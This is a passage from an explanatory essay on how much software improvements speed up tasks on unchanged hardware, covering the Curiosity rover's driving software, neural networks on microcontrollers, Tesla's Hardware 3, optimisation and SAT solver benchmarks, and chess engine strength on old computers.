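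*Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving* (Maimone, Patel and colleagues) describes new software that lets the rover start the next metre as soon as it has taken its pictures and analyses them while it drives. On a test rover on Earth, the average speed rose from 51.5 to 77.5 metres an hour, a speedup of 1.5, with individual results between 1.29 and 1.75. The analysis itself takes no less computing than before. Curiosity drives at over 100 metres an hour without any picture checks, so overlapping driving and analysis could at best have made it about twice as fast, and the software achieved roughly 60% of that possible gain.

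In the tests, the rover took about 70 seconds to cover a metre with the old software and 46 with the new. Digital Trends quotes a JPL engineer who said that the rover used to stop for a full minute after each segment and now stops "for just a moment or two". This sounds like a much larger gain because it leaves out the time spent moving.

The drawback is that the rover may notice a slip one metre later than before. The engineers accepted this because their rules already allowed the rover to drive up to 20 metres without checking.

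This fairly simple idea took eight years to reach Mars. Work began in 2015, but the first test on the full-scale rover hit a bug that the programmers could not reproduce on their own computers. They found it only in 2019, with a new simulator. Construction at the test site, the pandemic and a broken camera on the test rover then delayed the trials. The software became part of a larger release. *Six Years and 184 Tickets*, by Holloway, Denison and colleagues, reports that the release involved 27 developers, three and a half years of development and more than two years of testing. The installation finished on 7 April 2023, according to JPL's *NASA’s Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade* (2023).

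Such caution is reasonable when nobody can reach the machine to repair it. Holloway and colleagues recall that the Viking 1 mission ended when a software patch overwrote code that the lander needed to communicate with Earth. The speedup of 1.5, spread over the time since Curiosity landed, is a factor of only 1.04 per year.

### When the program does not fit

Memory also limited what Curiosity's programmers could do. Larger patches took much of the little free memory, and a complete replacement for the driving module would not have fitted in what remained.

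The problem is more severe on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip of the kind found in thermostats and toys. The STM32F746, for example, has a 216 MHz processor, 320 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of permanent storage. *CMSIS-NN* (Lai, Suda and Chandra, 2018) presented a library of neural-network routines for this chip's processor family. On a board with this chip, the library ran a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories 4.6 times faster than basic routines did. Much of the gain came from using instructions that perform two multiplications at once and from using each number several times after fetching it.

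A network that is too big for the chip's memory may not run at all, however fast the arithmetic is. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer turns each picture into 32 filtered versions of 112 by 112 pixels. At one byte per value, these take up 112 × 112 × 32 = 401,408 bytes, more than the chip's entire working memory. The network's roughly 3.4 million weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not fit in the permanent storage either. Programmers can sometimes get around the shortage of working memory by processing the picture in pieces, though this repeats some of the work.

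Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MCUNet*, designed the network and its code together. One program searched for a network that would fit the chip. Another generated code for that network and planned memory use across all its layers instead of one layer at a time. The code ran 1.7 to 3.3 times faster than earlier libraries, but the effect on accuracy was more important. They tested accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. With 320 kilobytes of working memory, a shrunken MobileNetV2 running on the CMSIS-NN library got fewer than 40% right, while the purpose-built network got about 56% with the same library and about 62% with its own code.

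The same method passed 70% on a chip with 512 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage, but that last step required different hardware. All of these networks also depended on much larger computers, which had found and trained them.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla set a far more ambitious goal for a computer that it had already sold. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that the company fitted its cars with equipment called Hardware 3 from early 2019 to early 2023. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented the Hardware 3 chip as the core of future unsupervised driving, in which nobody in the car needs to watch the road (刘, *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？*, 2026). Some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for the software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). Estimates of the number of cars with Hardware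 3 range from 3.5 to 4 million.

Later software did make these cars more capable. Updates became rarer after Hardware 4 arrived in 2023, and Hardware 3 received no major new version between February 2025 and June 2026. On 29 June 2026 Tesla began to release FSD v14 Lite, a reduced version of its Hardware 4 software. The company used distillation, in which a small neural network learns from examples provided by a larger one. The older cars can now park, pull out of parking spaces and reverse automatically. 刘 also lists better decisions at junctions and when merging, and less abrupt braking and steering. The driver still has to supervise. These improvements came partly from a larger network that Hardware 3 could not run.

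By then Musk had given up the original goal for these cars. On Tesla's earnings call of 22 April 2026, he said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" (quoted in Tesla Oracle, *Tesla HW3 vehicles can’t achieve Unsupervised FSD*, 2026). He blamed memory bandwidth, which is about 48 gigabytes a second on Hardware 3 and 384 on Hardware 4.

A large network's weights do not fit in the processor's cache, so the chip has to fetch them repeatedly from main memory. If a car makes 20 decisions a second, Hardware 3 can fetch at most 2.4 gigabytes for each decision, while Hardware 4 can fetch 19.2. Programmers can store each weight in fewer bits, or apply it to several camera images after fetching it once, but such methods only let the chip do more with the data it fetches and do not raise the limit.

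The bandwidth limit does not prove that unsupervised driving on Hardware 3 is impossible, because it restricts the size of the network and nobody knows how small a network could drive safely. Eight times the bandwidth has not been enough so far either. 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026) notes that FSD v15, which Tesla began to release on 21 November 2026, still requires supervision, and that the company plans to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Musk's statement still deserves some weight, because Tesla knows the chip better than anyone and the admission is likely to be expensive, but the company also knew the chip well when it made the promise in 2019.

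Apart from v14 Lite, every remedy Tesla has discussed involves replacing the computer. In 2024, Musk suggested a free upgrade. In April 2026, according to Electrek (2026), the company offered discounted trade-ins for Hardware 4 cars, and an upgrade for existing cars that would replace the computer and all the cameras. Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026) reports that Tesla gave no timetable or commitment for such upgrades on its July earnings call. In October, the company skipped a leading shareholder question on the subject (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk agreed that owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and receive a discount, but he gave no amount, date or conditions.

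The spacecraft engineers had an easier kind of goal because every improvement helped the mission. A program that sends images 2.5 times faster delivers 2.5 times as many images. Galileo's team could also accept slightly worse pictures. Unsupervised driving has a threshold that Tesla cannot lower, because the car must handle rare and unfamiliar situations safely with nobody watching. If a car drives ten times as far between dangerous mistakes but still makes them too often, its driver has to watch the road as closely as before.

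## How much faster have mathematical solvers become on unchanged computers?

Software gains are easier to measure in mathematical solvers than in consoles or spacecraft, because anyone can still run an old solver and a new one on the same problem from 2001, using the same computer. Records from consoles and spacecraft usually compare different games or missions. A solver is a general-purpose program that reads a problem from a file and returns an answer, or a proof that none exists. Airlines use solvers to schedule crews, and power companies use them to decide which plants to run.

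### Desks, bookcases and a work rota

Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 boards. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 board and earns $50, while a bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 boards and earns $40. Finding the most profitable mix is a linear program (LP), a problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. The best mix is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, which would earn $210.

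The workshop can't sell half a bookcase, so it really faces a mixed-integer problem, an LP in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Rounding the LP answer down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns $190, but 4 desks and no bookcases earn $200. Solvers find the best whole-number answer by branch and bound. They first ignore the whole-number rule and get 1.5 bookcases. Then they split the problem into a branch with at most 1 bookcase and a branch with at least 2, solve each as an LP, and split again where fractions remain. A branch's LP answer is an upper limit on what any whole-number answer in it can earn, so the solver drops the branch if it already has a whole-number answer at least as good. The workshop's problem takes five LPs, but the number of branches can grow enormously in larger problems. FICO, which makes the solver Xpress, gives the example of a company choosing 18 of 60 products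 to launch, which can be done in more than 925 trillion ways.

In SAT, short for satisfiability, every variable is true or false rather than a number. The solver must find values that satisfy a list of rules or prove that no such values exist. For example, a rota might require that Ann or Ben works, that Ann never works without Ben, and that Ben and Cat never work together. In every solution, Ben works and Cat doesn't.

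### Two decades of software on one desktop computer

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares solvers from both ends of that period on the same eight-core desktop computer. For each problem, it compares the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The old solvers were CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs only, MOSEK. The new ones were recent versions of these, plus Gurobi and, for linear programs only, COPT. On problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems.

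Both figures are geometric means, calculated by multiplying n speedups together and taking the nth root. If one problem becomes 100 times faster and another doesn't change, their geometric mean speedup is 10. The speedups varied widely. The old and new programs took about the same time on one mixed-integer problem, while some others that had needed up to 6,000 seconds now took a second or less.

A 50-fold speedup over 20 years averages a factor of 1.22 per year, or about 7 per decade. A 9-fold speedup over the same period averages a factor of 1.12 per year, or about 3 per decade.

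To measure the contribution of hardware, Koch and colleagues ran an old LP program on both a Pentium III and the new computer, which was 21 times faster on average. They repeated the test with network simplex, a method for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost, and the new computer was again about 20 times faster. However, CPLEX's network simplex code had not become measurably faster between the old version and the new one. Both versions took the same number of steps on every problem, so two decades of updates would not have sped up the work of someone who used only network simplex.

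The factor of 50 also depends on the machine. The test computer had eight cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, but the old mixed-integer solvers used only one core and, as 32-bit programs, could use at most 4 gigabytes. So some of the gain came from hardware that the old programs didn't use, as with the early PlayStation 3 games. On the Pentium III, the speedup would probably have been smaller.

However, the factor leaves out every problem that the old programs could not solve. The benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, the standard test collection, has 240 mixed-integer problems, including 149 that none of the old programs could solve in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new programs took 104 seconds on average for these 149 and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

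A faster computer would not have closed this gap. Across all the tests, only 14 problems took the old programs between two and 24 hours, so giving the programs 12 times as long, roughly equivalent to using a computer 12 times faster, added at most 14 solved problems. Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which a new algorithm first makes a problem solvable, then better algorithms and hardware both speed up the solution, and once the problem is easy, only better hardware helps.

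The LP zib03, with 29 million variables, went through the first two of these stages. No program could solve it in January 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in April 2009, and about ten years later modern programs took 16.5 hours. That is about 200 times faster, but partly because the later runs used a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory. Five mixed-integer problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite considerable effort.

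### From 37 to 8,125 with the same programs

An average over the whole benchmark set needs a running time for problems that the old programs never finished. One convention uses the time limit itself. Another, PAR-10, uses ten times the limit as a penalty, and PAR-100 uses a hundred times. Suppose the new program solves a problem in 100 seconds and the old one fails. With a one-hour limit the apparent speedup is 36, with a 24-hour limit it is 864, and with a 24-hour limit and PAR-10 it is 8,640. Koch and colleagues calculated the effect for MIPLIB 2017:

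| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | PAR-10 | PAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

They prefer to report the factor of 50 and the count of newly solvable problems separately. The figure of 335 probably understates the old programs' average disadvantage on this set, because those programs would have needed more than 24 hours for each problem they failed to solve. But problems tend to enter such collections because they are difficult, so a user with easier problems would have seen a smaller gain.

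Earlier studies of CPLEX alone, which Koch and colleagues review, also gave very different rates:

| Versions compared | Problems | Average speedup | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 1.30 |
| 1997 and 2002 | 758 | 12 | 1.64 |
| 2002 and 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 1.17 |

The speedup was far larger for difficult problems. Between 1997 and 2002, problems that had taken the older version of the solver over 27 hours became 528 times faster to solve on average.

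*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2017), a talk for Gurobi, gives a speedup of 29,530 for almost the same period as the first row. Both numbers seem to come from the same tests, with 1,852 problems, a limit of 30,000 seconds and the same first and last versions of CPLEX. The lower number, in the first row, compares those two versions directly. The time limit caps the speedup this method can show, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems in time. Bixby's number multiplies the gains from each version to the next. That avoids the cap, but it can combine gains on different problems, so there may be no typical problem that became 29,530 times faster. Bixby then multiplies by Gurobi's own gains since 2009 and gets a factor of 1.3 million since 1991, or 1.8 per year.

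In a talk, Bixby reported solving one production-planning linear program (LP) with 1.6 million variables using successive versions of the solver CPLEX on a single Pentium 4 computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, making the last about 43,500 times faster than the first. However, Bixby also said that LP methods had made little progress since 2004.

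### Old theorems in new programs

Bixby labels one of CPLEX's largest jumps, in 1998, "Mined Theoretical Backlog". The backlog consisted mainly of cutting planes, extra limits that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. In the workshop, adding one eighth of the labour limit to one quarter of the board limit gives

desks + bookcases ≤ 4.5

Since the workshop makes only whole desks and bookcases, their total can't exceed 4. With this limit added, the LP's best answer is 4 desks, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

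Ralph Gomory published the first general method for finding such cuts in 1958, and other mathematicians added more kinds in the 1970s and 1980s, but commercial solvers relied mostly on plain branch and bound until 1998. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off one kind of cut at a time. Performance fell most when they switched off a kind that Gomory had published in 1960. Much of the improvement programmers made in 1998 thus came from methods that had been in print for decades.

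Cuts save time by shrinking the search. On one of Bixby's supply-chain problems, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches, while the 2007 version added 215 cuts and examined 12 branches.

Presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search begins, can matter even more. Bixby describes a customer's problem with only 51 variables on which a solver examined 32 million branches in 1.4 days without improving its answer. The difficulty was similar to that of maximising *x* + *y* when 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 1 and both are whole numbers, possibly negative. The LP answer is 0.5. Whatever limit the solver puts on *x*, *y* can take up the remaining fraction, so branching never ends. Presolve divides the constraint by two and rounds the right-hand side down, which gives *x* + *y* ≤ 0 and solves the problem immediately.

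Credit is hard to divide among such ideas because they interact. If one presolve step removes some variables, another may then remove more, and if programmers switch one technique off, others often make up for part of the loss.

### SAT solvers on old and new machines

In the early 1990s, the leading SAT solvers guessed one value at a time, followed the consequences and backed up when they met a contradiction. Grasp, a 1996 solver by João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, also learned from each contradiction. Suppose it guesses that Ben is off work. The first rule of the rota then requires Ann to work, and the second forbids it. The solver records a new rule, that Ben must work, so it never tries that guess again. In a large problem, one learned rule can exclude a vast number of combinations. Chaff, a solver from 2001, traced consequences much faster and chose its next guess better.

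*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) gives a good indication of how much clause learning matters. It tests several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. On a 2019 computer, his basic solver without clause learning solved 4 of 200 problems, and his solver with it solved 98.

Their main experiment asked whether new solvers on an old computer would beat old solvers on a new one. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of the 200 problems:

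| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both groups solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

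New software raised the number of problems that at least one solver could solve from 87 to 124 on the 1999 computer, and from 124 to 198 on the 2019 computer. MapleSat did best on the new computer but was barely ahead of Grasp on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Because few people develop software for old machines, their owners may get only part of the benefit of new software.

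Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, which is a serious weakness in the experiment. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) found that Grasp and zChaff both report a solution to a problem that has none. They also found other discrepancies. They call the experiment "bogus" and argue that correcting it would make the new solvers look much better. Such errors may partly explain Grasp's surprisingly high score on the old computer.

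Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners. They repaired the old code so that it would compile with modern compilers, and ran everything on one type of processor from 2016. The 2,000 test problems came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in every set, including the oldest. Performance improved little in most years but jumped every three to five years.

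The clearest jump came in about 2005, when a program called SatELite began to simplify the rules before the search, partly by eliminating variables. From 2009, winning solvers also simplified the rules during the search. A later jump appears in 2016 on the older problem sets and in 2019 on the newest. Biere and colleagues attribute this later jump to several changes, including more aggressive elimination of variables and local search, which guesses a value for every variable and then changes the guesses that break rules.

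Grasp's two inventors, Marques-Silva (in 2019) and Sakallah (in 2023), argued that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues wrote their paper partly to refute this. They acknowledge a stake in the result, since all four enter the competitions or help run them.

Results outside competitions are mixed. Some programs call a SAT solver many times on slightly different versions of a problem. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 in one such use and found no improvement over MiniSat, a solver from the 2000s, except on two families of problems. In another such use, the newer solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. If a breakthrough means solving many more competition problems, the claim of stagnation is wrong. The claim is easier to defend if a breakthrough means an idea as important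 as clause learning, or if the user's problems look nothing like those in competitions.

### Tuning to the test

Developers of mixed-integer solvers also tune them on the problems that others will use to judge them. Koch and colleagues warn that heavy tuning on MIPLIB may have inflated their own estimate of progress. One check is to shuffle a problem's rows and columns, which leaves the mathematics unchanged but can change the solver's choices and make it much slower or faster. When they did this, the new programs running on one core varied about half as much as the old ones, so at least their gains don't depend on a lucky ordering of rows and columns.

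Shuffling had a larger effect in the independent benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann runs at Arizona State University. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk that he updated in March 2026, reports two runs of the MIPLIB 2017 problems in different random orders:

| Solver | Average time, 2025 order (seconds) | Average time, new order (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| OptVerse (Huawei) | 117 | 173 |
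| COPT (Cardinal Operations) | 133 | 101 |

Huawei's OptVerse went from a small lead over COPT to taking 1.7 times as long. Huawei had submitted OptVerse for the first run more than three weeks after COPT arrived, and Mittelmann put OptVerse's results in brackets. He warns of "over-tuning" with machine learning, though differences between program versions may also have affected the ranking.

Mittelmann keeps 16 of his 65 LP problems secret for this reason. On the 49 public ones, OptVerse took 1.45 times as long as COPT to find an optimal solution of a standard type. On all 65, it took 1.76 times as long, while the ratio for the open-source solver HiGHS hardly changed. OptVerse may have been tuned to the public problems, or the secret ones may just happen to suit it badly.

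Commercial rivalry has also made independent figures scarcer. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised that its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, based on only 99 of the 240 MIPLIB problems. Gurobi apologised, but the makers of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that Mittelmann remove the results for their solvers. Gurobi also withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. The most recent figures for these programs therefore come mainly from the companies that sell them.

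### The latest versions

Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* reports that version 14.0, from late 2026, solves mixed-integer problems 84 times as fast as version 1.1 on the same computer. Gurobi claimed a factor of 92 for version 13.0. The factor fell even though version 14.0 is faster, because Gurobi changed the computer and the set of problems between the two comparisons. Both factors cover only a group of harder problems and use PAR-10, which counts a run that times out as taking ten times the time limit, so they probably overstate the speedup for an ordinary user.

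Gains from one version to the next are much smaller. Gurobi 10.0 solved mixed-integer problems 13% faster than the previous version, and Gurobi 11.0 was another 8.6% faster. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports gains of 8.2% for mixed-integer problems and only 0.6% for LPs in version 13.0. Gurobi's *What's New* reports larger gains for version 14.0, of 26% for mixed-integer problems and 22–24% for the main LP methods. By Bixby's count, Gurobi became 43 times faster in about eight years, up to version 7.0. If the figures are even roughly comparable, the following decade added only another factor of two.

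The open-source solver SCIP has recently improved even more slowly. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) compared versions 9.0 and 10.0 on identical machines. Version 10.0 was 2% faster on mixed-integer linear problems, and 8% faster on those that took at least 100 seconds. It solved 888 cases, up from 886. SCIP had made better progress on nonlinear problems, whose formulas can include products and powers of the variables. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) reports that SCIP became 3.1 times faster on these between 2013 and 2022, on the same hardware, and that the number it solved rose from 54 to 108 in a test set of 183.

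HiGHS, another open-source solver, shows how much progress can depend on a few people. Hall (2025), in *What's new in HiGHS, and thanks to JuMP for its support!*, reported that its mixed-integer solver had not become any faster since its author, Leona Gottwald, left for FICO in 2022. Its LP solver did become faster. Parzen (2026), in *HiGHS HiPO*, describes only incremental gains on energy-planning models since 2021, followed by speedups of up to 15-fold from HiPO, a new LP method that the team released in late 2025. *Recent developments in HiPO* (HiGHS, 2026) gives average times on 45 energy models of 44.6 seconds for HiPO's first release and 23.6 seconds for the June 2026 version, a further 1.9-fold speedup. Much of this is catching up, since Hall noted that HiGHS's previous method had been far behind commercial programs.

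Some recent results come from graphics chips, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020. FICO reports speedups of up to 50-fold on large LPs. For the owner of an unchanged computer, such a chip is extra hardware, and Mittelmann lists these results separately. On his 65 LPs, COPT took an average of 25.3 seconds with an ordinary processor, 21.2 with an Nvidia H100 and 15.1 with the newer B200. PDHG, the method that suits these chips, mostly multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, and it also runs on ordinary processors. Gurobi 14.0 made its version of PDHG 74% faster on ordinary processors, so work that began with graphics chips in mind may also help people who don't have one.

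## How strong a chess program can old hardware run?

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. With later software, a home computer of the 1990s could probably have played at Kasparov's level. Old chess programs, like old solvers, still run, so testers can play them against new ones with any amount of thinking time.

### How an engine chooses a move

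A chess program, or engine, lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. At the end of each line of play, an evaluation function gives the position a score. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 810,000 positions (30⁴).

Programmers can make an engine stronger by improving how it evaluates positions or by having it skip useless lines. Suppose an engine has found a move that leads to an even game. If it then finds that another move would let its opponent win its queen, it can reject that move without checking any other replies. According to *Useful data*, a page by the developers of the free engine Stockfish, version 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to look 49 turns ahead from the start of a game. But version 17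 skips more lines, some of which may matter, so the gain in strength has to be measured by playing games.

Testers turn the results into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by games. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so any comparison with Kasparov's rating of about 2850 is approximate. Matches between versions of the same engine also exaggerate progress. Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' tests, but only 379 ahead on an independent list that included many other engines.

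### Slowing Stockfish down

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) seems to contain the first measurement of hardware overhang, the surplus that some people fear would build up during a pause in AI development. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could examine, and had it play about 10,000 games against older engines and slower copies of itself. Its rating fell to Kasparov's at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a home computer processor from 1994.

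A sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), gives detailed results. On an independent list, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 when it could examine about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke matched it against a copy with half the thinking time, and then kept halving:

| Positions per move (thousands) | Elo rating | Points lost by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
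| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The program lost 97 points in total over the first four halvings and 899 over the last four. The figures for single halvings are less reliable. The first ones are based on about 100 games each, and chance can easily shift a 100-game result by 15 to 20 points.

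The sequel used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead of general speed ratings, and moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. That date depends heavily on thinking time. According to the table, Stockfish 8 must examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would take 13 seconds to do this at 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes per move, a normal average for championship games, even a 386 from 1989 would examine 180,000 positions. The 1997 date therefore looks cautious, if the engine and human ratings are comparable.

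Ordinary computers took much longer to reach this level with the software of their own time. AI Impacts dates this to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, though it notes that winning one match does not prove Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. Hippke estimates the gap at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. The sequel's processor speeds give a wider range, since a mid-2000s processor ran Stockfish about 30 times faster than a typical 1997 processor and nearly 800 times faster than the 386. If the software of 2016 made up for that difference, software improved by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 per year after 2006.

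### Giving the old engine more time

Programmers write engines for the computers of their day, so a new engine may owe part of its lead to making better use of large machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a convincing set of tests to measure this effect. One test would run both engines on the old engine's hardware and find how little computing the new one needs to win. The other would use modern hardware and find how much computing the old engine needs to catch up.

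Hippke tried the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6.0, from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared two engines with a smaller gap between them. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is a factor of 1.54 per year, well above the 1.22 for mixed-integer solvers.

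Hippke names Stockfish 13 in the post's text, but the sample command runs a file called "sf14.exe". If version 14 played, the factor for version 13 would be somewhat lower. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that slower games would give similar results.

Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, so hardware contributed three doublings, compared with five from software. The split is different in Elo points. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing power, which is half of the 379-point gap on the independent list but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' tests. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49–94% of progress in chess, Go, weather prediction and two other fields to computing power. Such percentages depend so much on the scale and the period that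 the time factor is a better guide to what software contributed.

Stockfish's developers have made a similar comparison for later versions. In games with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, version 14 needed about 6 times as long to match version 17, released three years later. If this gain multiplies with the earlier one, the total since Stockfish 3 is a factor of about 190 in eleven years, or 1.6 per year. As with Bixby's chain of CPLEX versions, no single match has tested the total.

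A hobbyist, goni-K26, tested a larger gap directly in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), giving Stockfish 18 nine seconds per game and Houdini 6.03, a leading engine of 2017, 15 minutes. Both ran on one core of the same processor, with small time bonuses in the same ratio. Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5. This suggests a speedup of over 100 times in about eight years, or at least 1.7 times per year.

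goni-K26 concluded that time odds "simply don't matter anymore", but a second tournament contradicts this. Houdini again had 100 times as long as its opponents, this time 20 modern engines, and scored 52.5% in the first 240 games. Stockfish 17 led it by only 6.5 to 5.5. A factor of 100 was thus roughly enough to make up for the newer software. Another forum member objected that Houdini 6 was itself derived from Stockfish, which hardly matters here, since the match then compares an old relative of Stockfish with a new one.

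### Ten years on one processor

The longest record on unchanged hardware comes from the Computer Chess Index (2026), which tested Stockfish versions on an Intel i5-7500T, a modest desktop processor. The three columns of ratings are for games with about 8 seconds, 1 minute and 2.4 minutes per player, plus a small bonus for each move:

| Version | Released | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
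| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

From version 8 to version 18, Stockfish gained 521 points in the fastest games, but only 348 and 356 in the slower ones. A 521-point lead predicts a score of 95%, and a 348-point lead predicts 88%.

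These figures seem to show that new software helps less when the engine has more time, but the developers' comparison of versions 14 and 17 suggests the opposite when the gain is measured in thinking time. They estimate that version 14 needs 16 times as long to match version 17 in games with a minute per player, compared with 6 times in the fast games. Version 17 was still ahead at eight times as long, the longest they list, so the factor is above eight, but 16 is apparently an extrapolation. In Elo points, however, with balanced openings and equal time, version 17's lead fell from 108 in fast games to 72 in slow ones.

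Both results can be true because extra thinking time gains fewer Elo points in slow games than in fast ones. Rebel's *time odds matches* (2021) measured this for 11 engines. Doubling Stockfish 14's time from one second per move to two gained 38 points, while doubling it from eight to sixteen gained 24. Draws rose from 84% to 89%. Strong engines make so few losing mistakes that a better one often cannot win. The much weaker Fruit 2.1, which drew only about 40% of its games, gained 121 points from the first doubling and 112 from the last. The same Elo gain can therefore represent far more computing in slow games than in fast ones.

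Stockfish 19 came out later in 2026. Its announcement reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, close to the 46 reported for version 18 over version 17. Both figures come from matches between versions of the same engine. Version 18 gained only 10 to 31 points on the independent Computer Chess Index, and version 19 will probably also gain less than 44 there.

### The network trained elsewhere

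The largest jump came with version 12 in 2020. Until then, Stockfish had evaluated positions using hand-written rules for things like the value of each piece and the safety of the king. Lichess, a chess website, explains that version 12 could use a small neural network instead. Since a move changes the position of only one or two pieces, the engine updates the network's earlier result rather than calculating everything again. When the developers later switched this shortcut off, Stockfish slowed from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million.

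Even with the shortcut, the network roughly halved the search speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from a chess programming wiki. It still made the engine at least 80 points stronger in early tests, because judging each position better helped more than searching twice as many positions. On the i5-7500T, version 12 gained 168 points over version 11 in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. The three years before that had added 126 and 131 points, respectively.

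The network was an outside resource, because training it took far more computing than an i5-7500T could supply. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish 14's network was trained on graphics chips, using billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses much larger networks. Stockfish 18's developers used over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and Stockfish 19's used hundreds of billions. Even at 1,000 such evaluations a second, a generous rate for a large network, the i5-7500T would need over three years to produce 100 billion, and somebody would first have to train Leela's own network.

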